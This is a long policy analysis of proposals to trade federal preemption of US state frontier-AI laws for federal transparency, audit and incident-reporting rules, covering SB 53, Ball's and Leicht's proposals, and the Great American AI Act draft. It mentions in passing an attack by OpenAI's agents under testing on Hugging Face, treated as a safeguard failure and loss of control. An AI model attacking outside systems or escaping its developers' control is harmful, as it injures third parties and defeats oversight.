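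The main argument for stopping at disclosure is that nobody yet knows enough to write good safety standards. An essay in Lawfare, an online magazine on law and security, warns that premature regulation risks "permanently placing the U.S. on the wrong path". Newsom made a related complaint when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, saying that the bill would apply stringent standards to models because of their size, without enough regard for whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

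The Hugging Face attack gives this argument more support than safety groups might like. Legislators in California and New York thought carefully about dangerous AI in 2025 and concentrated on models that companies release to the public, but the first serious incident came from models that OpenAI was still testing. New York's abandoned release duty would probably not have applied to those models, because the bill exempted model evaluation. A strict standard written in 2025 could therefore have been very burdensome without covering this incident.

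But the same experience counts against a federal ceiling on disclosure. If lawmakers cannot foresee which standards they will need, they cannot foresee which reports they will need either, as SB 53's definition of an incident shows. The immaturity of standards is a reason to write laws that can be revised quickly. It is a stronger argument against detailed technical requirements than against a general duty of reasonable care, because what counts as reasonable changes as the industry learns.

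ARI and the defenders of disclosure also disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Under ARI's plan, agencies would base minimum standards on the practices that companies disclose, which requires several years of good disclosure first. Both sides could accept a law that began with transparency, but they disagree about whether states should lose the power to add their own requirements in the meantime.

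### Sponsoring the law in California and refusing it in Congress

Encode and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53, while ARI called it woefully inadequate for the country. A group can support SB 53 as a state law and still oppose it as a federal ceiling, which would stop states from adding to it, as New York and Illinois have done. Amendments had also weakened the bill, and a sponsor may still prefer a weak law to none.

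California has since gone further too. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organizations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which requires a state registry of AI auditors by 2029. After that, unregistered auditors may not do the work the law covers, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

As Xinhua describes them, California's new AI laws regulate who may carry out an audit but do not require any developer to hire an auditor. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that audits are compulsory. Even so, California has started to build the verification system that ARI found missing, within a year of settling for a law without one. OpenAI supported both bills and called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. The Business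 Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared that California would create its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still being developed.

A federal ceiling would have put all of these state additions in doubt. The additions are fairly modest, though, and no state has a substantive safety rule for frontier models in force. If states continue this way, a federal version of SB 53 would deprive the public of better disclosure and better checks on that disclosure. The public would lose much more only if a state eventually passed a release duty and kept it.

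A federal copy of SB 53 would also add less than it appears to. Brookings, a Washington think tank, points out that most major AI companies operate in California and are unlikely to follow different safety practices in different states, so the law "effectively establishes a national compliance standard". People in Ohio, for example, already benefit from OpenAI's published framework. Congress would be asking states to give up their power to regulate in exchange for a law whose main effects they already have.

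People who dislike state regulation also worry that if California's rules apply everywhere in practice, Californians are deciding how much risk the whole country should take. The Lawfare essay calls this the most fundamental problem with leaving AI to the states. The complaint has some merit, and the reply about floors and ceilings does not answer it, because a federal floor would leave California just as free to set stricter rules for everyone. Still, someone who objects to California's influence has little reason to make a California statute permanent national law.

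Another Lawfare essay, which defends the state safety bills, argues that people who would rather wait for Congress should be able to describe a better law and have reason to think Congress will offer it. In November 2025, ARI met only the first condition. It could outline the law it wanted, but Congress was not offering one. ARI could still wait, however, because rejecting a weak federal law left SB 53 in force and the other states free to act, whereas someone who rejects a state law in the hope of a federal one may end up with neither.

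The reply is weakest against a federal law designed to adapt over time. A sunset clause would give states back their power to act after a few years, and an agency with broad authority over definitions and standards could respond to something like the Hugging Face attack faster than most legislatures. By asking for such an agency, ARI implied that the states' power to act partly substitutes for one. How much the states would lose would then depend on whether the agency used its authority, and a president who dislikes regulation could keep it from doing so.

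## Proposals to trade preemption for a federal transparency law, and the replies

In the weeks after California enacted SB 53, two writers outside Congress proposed what safety groups might get in return for accepting preemption. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, drafted a complete bill that paired a federal transparency law with a three-year limit on certain state laws. Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, urged safety advocates to bargain but thought they should ask for more than Ball offered.

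### Ball's draft bill

Ball (2025) proposed two disclosure duties in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. The first would apply to developers that had spent at least $1 billion on frontier AI research over the previous three years. They would have to publish a safety framework stating which capabilities they consider dangerous, how they test for them, what safeguards they use, and when they would stop training or deploying a model. Ball explained in his newsletter essay *Be It Enacted* that a spending threshold would cover companies such as Safe Superintelligence, which spends heavily on research but plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence. A company with nothing to sell would fall below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold.

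The second duty would apply to companies that make language models mainly for children, and to companies with at least 25 million monthly users in the United States whose products minors might use. They would have to publish a "model specification" that explains how they want the model to behave, which rules it must never break, and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. An annex would describe any steps they take to protect minors from sexual content and self-harm, but the bill sets no standard for those steps.

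In return, for three years no state could adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in four areas: algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. The limit would cover only rules on how developers build, train, evaluate or release models. A state could still ban landlords from using rent-setting software, for example, but could not tell the software's developer how to train it. Generally applicable laws would remain in force. The federal disclosure duties would be permanent.

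Ball thinks negligence and other common law already make AI companies liable for harm, because AI lacks the legal protection that websites have for what their users post. He expects detailed government rules on frontier risks to cause more problems than they solve while the technology is so new. He also told companies that transparency was "as modest a cost to bear" for three years of preemption as they could hope for.

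Bullock called the transparency rules slightly stronger than existing state ones. That is true of what a framework must contain, and Ball's definition of a critical safety incident is also broader than SB 53's, since it includes any theft of an unreleased model, even if nobody is hurt. But the draft is weaker in other ways. It lets companies set their own deadlines for reporting incidents, and it does not protect whistleblowers. It also does not expressly require a company to follow its framework, although the FTC, which would enforce the law, could probably treat a broken public promise as deception.

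It is unclear whether the draft would override SB 53. Ball writes in the essay that states could not *enact* laws in the four areas, which suggests that existing laws would survive, but the bill also forbids states to *enforce* such laws. If SB 53 did fall within the ban, the exception for generally applicable laws would probably not save it, because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, SB 53 imposes requirements specifically on AI companies.

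The draft also has a gap that favors safety groups, because catastrophic risk is not one of the four areas it would preempt. It covers disclosure mandates, such as a state law that makes developers publish safety assessments, but not a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Read literally, Ball's bill could suspend California's disclosure rules while letting New York revive the release ban it dropped. Ball probably did not intend this, since the bill's opening findings call prescriptive regulation of AI development inappropriate, and a court might give weight to those findings. Safety groups negotiating over this text would have had good reason to ask for an explicit exemption for substantive safety rules.

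### Leicht's case for a deal

Anton Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, started from a prediction about politics. His argument has four premises:

1. Voters are growing more worried about AI, but mainly about jobs and children. Politicians can respond with laws on those subjects that do nothing about frontier risks.
2. Safety advocates carry little weight in the broad coalition that defeated the moratorium. Every member had a favorite state law to defend, but a union has no particular reason to fight for rules on biological weapons. If negotiators must drop a clause to satisfy industry, they will drop the one on frontier safety.
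3. Safety advocates will lose influence as the industry spends more on elections. Leading the Future could use its $100 million to scare members of Congress away from safety groups. It would find it harder to do this to groups that speak for children or workers, because voters care more about those issues.
4. Supporters of preemption in the technology industry are losing ground too, as the public turns against AI, so they also have reason to settle.

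Leicht concluded that both sides should make a deal before the November 2026 midterm elections. Under the deal, Congress would pass narrow but strong rules on frontier safety and override state laws on a wider range of subjects. He did not list those subjects or say how long preemption should last. He said that putting SB 53 into federal law would not be enough to persuade safety groups to risk their alliances, and that they would need at least some light testing of models before release or minimal regulation of the companies themselves.

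Others also thought Ball's offer was too small. The Astral Codex Ten post *Links For October 2025* described the draft as an attempt to split safety groups from the coalition against preemption. It quoted the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, who liked Ball's basic approach but wanted something "non-trivially stronger", especially on outside audits.

Leicht's first three premises give safety groups a reason to worry about waiting, but they do not show that a deal could pass. The second premise also makes it harder to see why industry would make concessions to get one, because if safety groups are minor members of the coalition, the unions, child-safety groups and state officials could block preemption without them. Leicht suggested winning over a few lawmakers by adding their favorite issues to the deal and handling child safety in separate bills. That might secure some votes, but most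 bills need 60 in the Senate.

Leicht also wanted the talks to begin in private. Groups with close ties to the coalition could "voice mild alibi reservations" in public while telling congressional offices that they would not fight the deal, though he published this plan, so their allies could read it too.

A week later, Leicht argued in *The Devil You Know* that safety advocates should not hope for the downfall of the "tech right", the pro-technology faction around David Sacks in the White House, because he expected populists with a poor grasp of AI to replace it. He accepted that safety advocates could hardly make peace with this faction while it was attacking them, so it would have to change its behavior too.

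### The case for refusing

Shakeel Hashim replied to both writers in Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Transformer's main funder was Open Philanthropy, which also funds the Center for AI Safety, so Hashim was not a neutral observer. He argued that Leicht had overestimated the influence of the industry's election money. Leading the Future modeled itself on Fairshake, a feared cryptocurrency committee, but Hashim saw little evidence that Fairshake had swung elections. He also thought the deal could not pass, because each exemption added to attract Democrats would probably lose Republican votes.

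Hashim worried mainly that a deal would damage safety advocates' coalition. He agreed with Leicht that other issues would probably overshadow frontier safety, but he thought this made allies more valuable. If safety advocates abandoned consumer and child-safety groups, he argued, they would confirm suspicions that they were in league with industry and would struggle to find partners for the next fight. His concern seems right for a deal like Ball's. States would lose power over pricing, discrimination and mental health, which matter greatly to those groups, while AI safety groups would get a law much like the one they already had in California.

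In TechCrunch's *California's new AI safety law* (2025), Adam Billen of Encode said he expected a federal bill that supporters would present as a middle ground but that would override state laws. He said replacing all state AI bills with SB 53 was "probably not a very good idea", since legislators had designed it for "a particular subset of things". Billen also argued that companies were already doing most of what SB 53 required. That helped him defend the law as a light burden, but it also means a federal copy would have changed companies' behavior very little.

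The argument that disclosure is already law has become stronger since Ball wrote. California was then the only state that had enacted a frontier law, and New York and Illinois have since followed. Leicht conceded that the threat to SB 53 was too small to push safety groups into a deal. A federal law would still provide some insurance, because a state can weaken its own act, as New York did. State Senator Scott Wiener also said SB 53 would make a good national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), though a national standard could still let states pass stricter laws.

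Groups that reject preemption also argue that it is hard to reverse. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), argued that disclosure without verification or minimum standards is too weak, and warned that Congress could "lock in" an outdated law. Ball's three-year limit answers part of this concern well, because states would recover their powers if Congress did nothing. But Congress might extend preemption, as it extended the three-year ban on internet access taxes. ARI also wanted the FTC to be able to change which developers and incidents the law covers. Ball's draft would not give the agency that power, though it could write rules on matters such as the format of disclosures and when a modified model needs new tests.

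A coalition partner might object even to a temporary deal. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* contends that weak regulation is as bad as none, citing Washington State's facial recognition law. Many advocates had wanted a ban on police use, but the state passed a Microsoft-backed law that provided for optional audits and consultation. The essay nonetheless agrees with Anthropic's Dario Amodei that AI companies should face transparency requirements. The danger it describes is greatest when a weak law prevents a stronger one, so it matters a great deal whether Ball's draft would leave states free to pass release bans.

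Finally, refusers could hope for a better offer. After the attempt to attach preemption to the defense bill failed in December 2025, Transformer predicted that industry would have to "concede far more ground" next time. It noted that Nathan Leamer, whose organization had received money from Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman, had already endorsed a framework that would have seemed too expansive six months earlier. But later offers could also be worse. The White House framework of March 2026 included no requirement for safety disclosures from frontier developers, so on that subject it was worse than Ball's draft.

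### A bird in the hand

Months before Ball made his offer, Salib (2025), a law professor, had warned against waiting for a better law. In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, he criticized people who accept that AI could cause disasters but oppose each bill written to prevent them. Among them he named Ball, Kevin Frazier and Alan Rozenshtein, who had all objected to state safety bills and preferred a uniform federal law.

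Salib, who is skeptical of most AI regulation, accepted many of the complaints about vague terms, scarce enforcement staff and burdens on small firms. But he pointed out that such complaints apply to almost any law. SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act were better than most AI bills in these respects, because they covered only companies that spent over $100 million on training and let them choose their own safeguards.

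Salib also thought that worries about a patchwork were premature. In June 2025 no state had a law aimed at catastrophic AI risk, so the first one to pass would have no others to conflict with. Other states might copy it, and if bad or conflicting laws spread, Congress could preempt them later. Opponents of state laws were counting on a federal safety law that the Trump administration did not want to sign. Salib considered the moratorium's ten years a very long time in AI.

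Events have supported much of this. New York and Illinois copied California's definitions. Congress had not passed a frontier safety law by December 2026, so a group that gave up state laws in 2025 in the hope of a federal one would still not have it.

Salib's argument against rejecting a decent state bill because a better federal one is imaginable may also apply to groups that would reject a decent federal bill in the hope of a stricter one. Ball's draft did not yet pose that problem, because it was a proposal in a newsletter, not an offer from Congress, and rejecting it left SB 53 in place.

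### Bullock's rule, applied to Ball's draft

Bullock proposed judging any such trade by whether the scope of preemption matches the scope of the federal policy that comes with it. If Congress protects AI whistleblowers and requires transparency from frontier developers, he wrote, it should override only state laws on those two subjects, such as the corresponding sections of SB 53. A broader federal regime could justify broader preemption. For instance, courts have read the Atomic Energy Act as overriding state laws on how companies build and run nuclear plants, but many other state laws on those plants survive. Similarly, a federal law on frontier safety might override state laws on the same subject, but should not affect state rules for self-driving cars.

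Ball's draft fits this rule only in part.

| What states could not regulate for three years | What developers would owe under federal law | Match |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of frontier risks | A published safety framework | Close |
| Other disclosure, such as labels on AI-generated content | A model specification, for some chatbots | Slight |
| Mental health | An annex on protecting minors, for some chatbots | Slight |
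| Algorithmic discrimination | Nothing new | None |
| Algorithmic pricing | Nothing new | None |

The draft also limits state rules on far more companies than it would regulate. Anyone who trains or fine-tunes a model counts as a developer, but the new federal duties apply only to large spenders and companies with popular chatbots or models for children. A small company that fine-tunes a therapy chatbot for a million adults, for example, would not have to make any federal disclosures, and for three years no state could make it test the model for signs that it worsens depression. States could still regulate how the company offers the service.

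Bullock judged the draft less harshly than one might expect given his rule, saying it struck "approximately the correct balance", though he declined to say whether the trade was good policy. He liked that Ball had named specific categories of state law and set a time limit, but he found the mental health category too broad and suspected that Ball had meant only AI therapy. He also thought the three-year limit might be too long, since ChatGPT had not existed three years earlier, and suggested two years.

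Another of Bullock's principles poses a bigger problem for Ball's proposal. Bullock wrote that Congress may sometimes ban state rules without replacing them, but only after deciding that nobody should regulate that subject. Ball wanted a "learning period" because Congress had not decided. He acknowledged Bullock's point, saying it was "hard to know what to preempt" before knowing what policy the country wanted.

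Leicht rejected the matching rule almost explicitly. He told safety advocates to keep regulation narrower in scope than preemption, because otherwise industry would gain too little. This is a problem for a matched trade, since the state frontier laws are light and similar to one another, and companies would not concede much to be rid of them alone. Hashim nevertheless favored such a trade. He proposed federal rules on transparency, legal authority for CAISI and perhaps a testing regime, in exchange for preemption on those subjects only. Companies would have more reason to accept it if they expected states to pass stricter laws. Fu and Phillips-Robins found the same pattern with nutrition labels and car exhaust.

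Like any form of one-to-one preemption, Bullock's rule leaves open how strict the federal rules should be. People can also disagree about what a clause covers. Bullock later called the preemption in a June 2026 House draft "sweeping", while Out of Control's *A Missing Word Makes a Big Difference* described the same clause as extremely narrow.

### Leicht's premises a year later

Leicht was largely right that public worry would turn into policy on other subjects first. In June 2026, Turner Loesel wrote in *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* that administration officials had been gauging support for trading preemption for rules on children's online safety and digital likenesses. That trade would have given safety groups nothing on frontier risks. Veronica Irwin similarly warned in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* that a chatbot bill could let politicians say they had acted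 while harder issues stayed unresolved.

He was less successful in predicting that safety groups' opportunities would shrink. He had written that warning shots (early incidents that reveal a danger) would not be enough to produce frontier policy. By mid-2026 the White House was blocking releases of frontier models, and Out of Control argued that this had created "more room than ever" for a deal in Congress. The pressure came mostly from national security concerns, so it does not refute his claim about voters. In a footnote to his second essay, Leicht had also acknowledged that a security-related warning shot might shift control of AI policy to the national security agencies, but he thought nobody could plan for one.

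The assumption that industry and its allies would want to settle looked wrong at first. House leaders began the November 2025 fight over the defense bill without having published a federal standard. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #143* (2025) described the White House as trying to force through a full moratorium "without any substantive Federal framework proposal". Safety groups had no deal to accept at that point, whatever they thought of Ball's terms.

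By June 2026, members of both parties had sponsored a House draft bill that combined federal rules for AI with three years of preemption, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Safety groups could therefore still bargain after refusing Ball's terms. It is less clear whether the new terms were better for them, because DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state frontier laws. Leicht's prediction that bargaining would become harder after the midterms is still untested, since the new Congress does not take office until January 3, 2027.

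## The Great American AI Act draft: audits and federal rulemaking in return for broad preemption

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026. It would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have put frontier developers under outside auditors and a federal regulator. ARI had asked for both in November 2025 but opposed the draft the day it came out.

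The text was a discussion draft, which sponsors publish to collect comments before they introduce a bill. Two more members from each party supported it (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Obernolte had backed the 2025 moratorium. He spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026). Trahan wrote that she joined because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities, announced in April.

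### What developers would owe

The draft takes its disclosure requirements largely from SB 53, some almost word for word. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, large frontier developers would have to produce the same kind of frameworks and model reports. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency, the same deadlines as in California.

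Parts of the draft are weaker than state law. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours for most incident reports. The Future of Privacy Forum also points out that the draft exempts any company with revenue of $50 million or less, while the state laws require at least basic reports from every company that trains a large enough model. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a July 2026 essay from the Canary Institute, cites Safe Superintelligence, which has raised over $3 billion but sells nothing. If it trained a frontier model, it would not have to file reports under the draft, and the draft would probably also remove its duties under state law.

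The draft's definition of an incident is mostly better than the one in California's SB 53, because it includes events in which nobody is hurt. SB 53 did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July. The Canary essay finds that the draft would have covered it both as a failure of safeguards and as a loss of control. OpenAI would have had to send CAISI a confidential report, though it could have kept using the models.

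The audits are the largest addition. Within a year of enactment, and every six months after that, a large developer would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private auditor licensed by CAISI. The auditor would see unredacted documents and check whether the company had followed its framework. It would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards were good enough, which Illinois does not require of its auditors. CAISI could order extra audits after a serious incident. DLA Piper notes that auditors who found a violation involving imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to prosecutors.

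The Commerce Department could also write rules setting the "form, manner, and minimum quality" of frameworks and model reports. Bullock gives the example of xAI, which complies with SB 53 by publishing a framework that gives only a cursory description of its practices. Commerce could demand more, which California has no realistic way to do.

CAISI's rules for auditors would cover licensing, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of an audit. Bullock thinks Illinois's audit system will get worse without such rules, because developers pay their own auditors and will prefer lenient ones. Developers would still pay under the federal draft, so audit quality would depend heavily on CAISI's willingness to revoke licenses. The draft also makes auditors immune from lawsuits by people harmed by a model they approved.

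The sponsors wanted to give CAISI $100 million a year, up from $15 million. Congress would still have to appropriate the money in a separate bill, as Trahan acknowledged.

A company that broke the rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas the maximum under SB 53 is $1 million per violation. The Canary essay calculates that a company with $30 billion in revenue that defied one requirement for a whole year would owe at most about 1 percent of that revenue in fines. States would lose the power to write rules on AI development, but their attorneys general could receive the audit reports and sue under the federal law.

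The draft did well when measured against ARI's November 2025 memo. It provided for third-party checks, which ARI had found missing from SB 53, and for an agency that could revise what companies must report. It partly addressed standards and did little about emergencies.

### When an auditor finds a problem

If an auditor concludes that a company's safeguards would not stop its newest model from helping someone make a biological weapon, the auditor must tell CAISI, but the draft does not clearly require the company to do anything about it. Bullock found penalties for failing to hire an auditor or withholding records, but no clear penalty for having inadequate safeguards. A prosecutor could ask a court for an injunction, but would have to show that the company had broken the law.

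CAISI might try to close this gap with a rule that makes companies fix what auditors find. Bullock doubts that the rule would survive in court, because judges have become skeptical of agencies that read broad powers into general language. He wants Congress to write the duty into the statute.

The timing of the audits is another weakness. A company could release several models between audits, and its own report on each model would be due only "before or concurrently with" the release. If it published a model's weights, the numerical values needed to run a copy, it could never take them back. The Canary essay also found nothing in the draft to ensure that companies release the same model they assess, and proposed that auditors record a digital fingerprint of each.

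The standard for judging safeguards is also loose. The auditor would assess whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the draft defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. The *FRONTIER Act* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026), the sponsors' revised bill, keeps the same test. A developer could answer almost any finding by citing its model's potential benefits, such as diseases it might help cure. Under New York's abandoned release ban, a court would have made a similar judgment and could have stopped the release.

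An employee who learned of the bad audit might have no protection either. The draft protects people who report violations of federal law, and weak safeguards might not violate any. Obernolte's own AI Whistleblower Protection Act, from which the sponsors borrowed, also protects people who report serious dangers that break no law. Bullock called the omission of this protection a serious defect, but said Trahan's office had signaled it might fix both this and the enforcement gap.

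Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) was therefore close to right when it said in *How the Great American AI Act Harms Workers, Children, and Civil Rights* (2026) that the draft had "no substantive requirements for model safety". But the draft went well beyond disclosure, since an outsider would judge each company's safeguards and the government could refuse to accept an empty framework. ARI had suggested that agencies turn companies' best practices into minimum requirements, yet its critique does not mention that the draft gave Commerce some of the power to do that.

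### Which state laws would fall

The draft would bar states for three years from having or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. It defines development as what a developer does with a model before deploying it, including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether it is safe to release. States would keep generally applicable laws, the common law, and their rules on how companies offer and use AI after deployment.

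| State law | Sponsors' view | Bullock's view |
|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | "Federalized" | Preempted |
| California's AB 2013, on summaries of training data | Preempted | Almost certainly preempted |
| California's SB 942, on watermarks in AI-generated content | Partly preempted | Not discussed |
| Texas's TRAIGA, which bans developing AI to make child sexual abuse material, among other things | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
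| Colorado's SB 189, the milder successor to its discrimination law | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
| Some California privacy rules on automated decisions | Not named | Almost certainly preempted |
| Chatbot laws for children, such as Idaho's | Preserved as rules on deployment | Uncertain |

The sponsors' list comes from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the draft does not distinguish "federalized" from preemption, so the term has no separate legal meaning here.

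Even by the sponsors' account, the draft did not replace every state rule with an equivalent federal one. AB 2013 requires developers of every size to describe their training data. The draft would have preempted that law without a federal replacement for small companies, and the reports it required from large ones covered other subjects. The sponsors offered voluntary standards for watermarks. These gaps arise because the preemption clause covers "any" AI model, while the new federal duties apply only to frontier developers.

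Texas's law poses a problem for the sponsors, who say that general laws on child sexual abuse material would survive preemption. A ban on possessing such images surely would, but the Texas law also singles out people who develop AI systems to produce them, and that provision looks like a regulation specifically of AI development.

Bullock's longer list depends on how courts would read "specifically regulating", a phrase that no existing preemption statute contains. It is narrower than "relating to", which would cover any state law connected to AI development. But he thinks it is broader than "expressly regulates", the wording of the federal law on spam email. Under that wording, a court looks only at whether the state law names the forbidden subject. Under the draft, he expects a court to look at what the state law requires companies to do.

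His main example is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Congress had barred states from setting rules for how slaughterhouses operate, and California had banned the sale of certain pork. The Supreme Court struck down the sales ban because it "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, the Court reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed. California won a later pork case in 2023, but the challengers there relied on the dormant Commerce Clause and had no preemption statute to cite.

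The comparison is good but imperfect, because the meat statute has a broader preemption clause, as Bullock concedes, and the draft expressly protects state rules on offering AI products. He accepts that this exception would preserve some laws that affect development indirectly. But he expects a law to be preempted if its main function is to regulate development, or if companies can realistically obey it only by changing how they develop models.

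Courts could also strike down the federal transparency rules but leave preemption in place. Developers might argue that the rules violate the First Amendment by compelling them to speak. The Canary essay notes that if they won, courts would presume that the rest of the law stands, so states could remain barred from regulating development. That ban might then be challenged under *Murphy v. NCAA*, but nobody knows whether the challenge would succeed. Congress could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that voids each part if the other is struck down.

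### A chatbot law that reaches training

Suppose a state fines any company that offers children a companion chatbot that encourages self-harm. One company installs a filter that blocks dangerous messages but misses encouragement that builds up over weeks of conversation. The company's engineers find that they can fix this only by fine-tuning the model again.

As the sponsors read the draft, the law survives because it regulates what the company offers to the public. When asked about such a law in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, Trahan said she wanted it to work. DLA Piper also expected laws on companion chatbots to remain in force.

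The company would reply that fine-tuning a model before release is development under the draft's definition. If the company can comply with the state law only by fine-tuning, the law works as a command to developers, just as California's sales ban worked as a command to slaughterhouses.

The state could answer that the company is free to keep children off the service. This answer is weak because the Court struck down the ban even though a slaughterhouse could have sold its pork outside California. The state would do better to rely on the exception for rules on offering a product. It could add that the chatbot is already on the market, so the company would not be correcting it "prior to" deployment. The company would say that the corrected version is a new model. Bullock sensibly lists such laws as uncertain.

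The result might depend on how well filters work at the time of the lawsuit. If a filter could have solved the problem, the state law does not require changing how the model is trained and is probably not preempted. A company that wanted to escape the law would therefore have a reason to testify that its filters were inadequate.

ARI argued that the distinction between development and deployment does not hold because "all core safety work" happens in development. This is an overstatement, because companies that deploy someone else's model can check users' ages, restrict topics and monitor conversations. But they usually cannot retrain the model, so they cannot prevent some harms. ARI is right that those harms would be the hardest for a state to address if it could not regulate development.

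The sponsors could have added a sentence preserving state product laws even when a company must retrain its model to comply. That would have saved the chatbot law, but it would also have let a state ban the sale of any model not trained in an approved way, a loophole the Supreme Court closed for meat. Trahan told Hendrix that drawing the line was "genuinely difficult" but possible, and that the sunset would limit the damage from drawing it badly.

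### What the opponents said

Before the draft was public, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had spent a month gathering petitions in Massachusetts with Encode, Public Citizen and others. In the week of the release, it began running ads there urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI legislation. When the draft appeared, ARI's president, Brad Carson, called restricting states' power to regulate AI "a generational mistake" in ARI's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws*. His main complaint was that the draft would turn a minimum standard into a maximum just as the technology was changing fastest.

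A year earlier, Carson had been open to discussing preemption of a "targeted set" of state laws as part of a federal framework. ARI still said it would never oppose a framework "simply because it does not go as far as we would prefer". Its objection to the clause is consistent with these positions if the clause is as broad as ARI believed, because a ban on state rules for developing any AI model is not very targeted. ARI's complaint about the ceiling is harder to reconcile with them, because that complaint applies to narrow preemption too.

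Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI was more welcoming. He praised the sponsors for working across party lines and for taking catastrophic risk and loss of control seriously. But he told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that states had done far more on child safety and consumer protection. On frontier risks alone, the draft largely met his test, since it added better audits and stronger powers to what the states required. It failed on subjects such as training data, where it removed a state rule without a binding replacement. His child safety example supports his criticism only if Bullock's fears about chatbot laws are correct.

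The Alliance also joined more than 130 organizations in a letter to congressional leaders, Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*. Most of the signers were unions, artists, parents' groups and consumer advocates. ARI, Encode and FLI did not sign, but the signers still addressed frontier risk, objecting that the draft would not require any company to make its product safe or withhold a dangerous one from sale.

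Their best argument was about the cost of litigation. If AI companies can plausibly claim that almost any state law regulates development, an attorney general with a small budget may decide not to bring a case. "Preemption does not have to win in court to win," they wrote. They had some evidence that companies would make this claim. When California considered a bill in 2025 to keep certain chatbots away from children, critics complained that companies would have to change how they trained and tested their models.

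Other parts of the letter are less convincing. The signers denied that the clause was narrower than the 2025 moratorium, but the moratorium would have covered state rules on the use of AI, which this draft expressly spared. They also asked for a federal floor that states could build on, which rules out preemption. Yet they told Congress not to take state laws away until it offered "far stronger protections than the state laws on each area it would erase", which would allow preemption once Congress met that condition.

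On June 16, 203 legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress against the clause. ARI helped organize and write the letter, according to the Office of Senator Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The letter had fewer signers than those of June and November 2025, but nearly half (98) were Republicans, up from a little over a third in November. Trump's support for preemption had evidently not persuaded many Republican state legislators.

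MacKenzie's *Over 200 State Lawmakers Call on Congress to Oppose Great American AI* quotes the legislators' complaint that the draft would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". The draft did have a detailed framework for frontier risks, so the complaint is wrong on that point, but it is fairer about the laws the legislators gave as examples, which covered copyrighted training data, discrimination and privacy.

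The safety groups probably did not decide the draft's fate, since it had many other opponents. The AFL-CIO and the American Federation of Teachers responded with a "hard no". House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft could not serve as the basis for productive dialogue. Axios reported that the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, preferred to look elsewhere for AI legislation. Two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft.

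### The cost of waiting

Anton Leicht, who had urged safety advocates to bargain in 2025, stressed the importance of building up the federal government's capacity to regulate AI. Bullock agrees, arguing that AI may create severe national security risks within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, the federal government will have to do most of the serious regulating, because states lack the expertise, the money and the constitutional role. An agency cannot build that capacity in a few months, so Bullock thinks Congress should start now, even with an imperfect law. On this view, a federal law that copies state rules has value beyond its provisions, because officials would learn by administering it.

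The 130 organizations answered that Congress could fund CAISI and license auditors "whenever it likes", without taking anything from the states. Congress has the legal power to do so, but it is doubtful that it would. The Canary essay describes a separate Obernolte bill on CAISI that contained no preemption, which the House Science Committee approved 29 to 0. That bill offered $20 million a year and gave CAISI no power to make or enforce rules. One bill is weak evidence, but it suggests that the stronger agency was one of the concessions Obernolte was willing to make for preemption.

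Events in June made delay look worse. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it. Bullock left open whether the decision was wise, but he objected that officials had improvised with powers meant for other things and had given Anthropic no due process. He expects that without a statute, officials will keep handling dangerous models case by case, and increasingly as a matter of national security.

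This is a good reason to want a federal law, but the draft would have solved only part of the problem. It gave officials no clear power to hold back a model, so if another Fable 5 had alarmed them, they would probably have turned to export controls again. Regular audits and incident reports might at least have warned them sooner.

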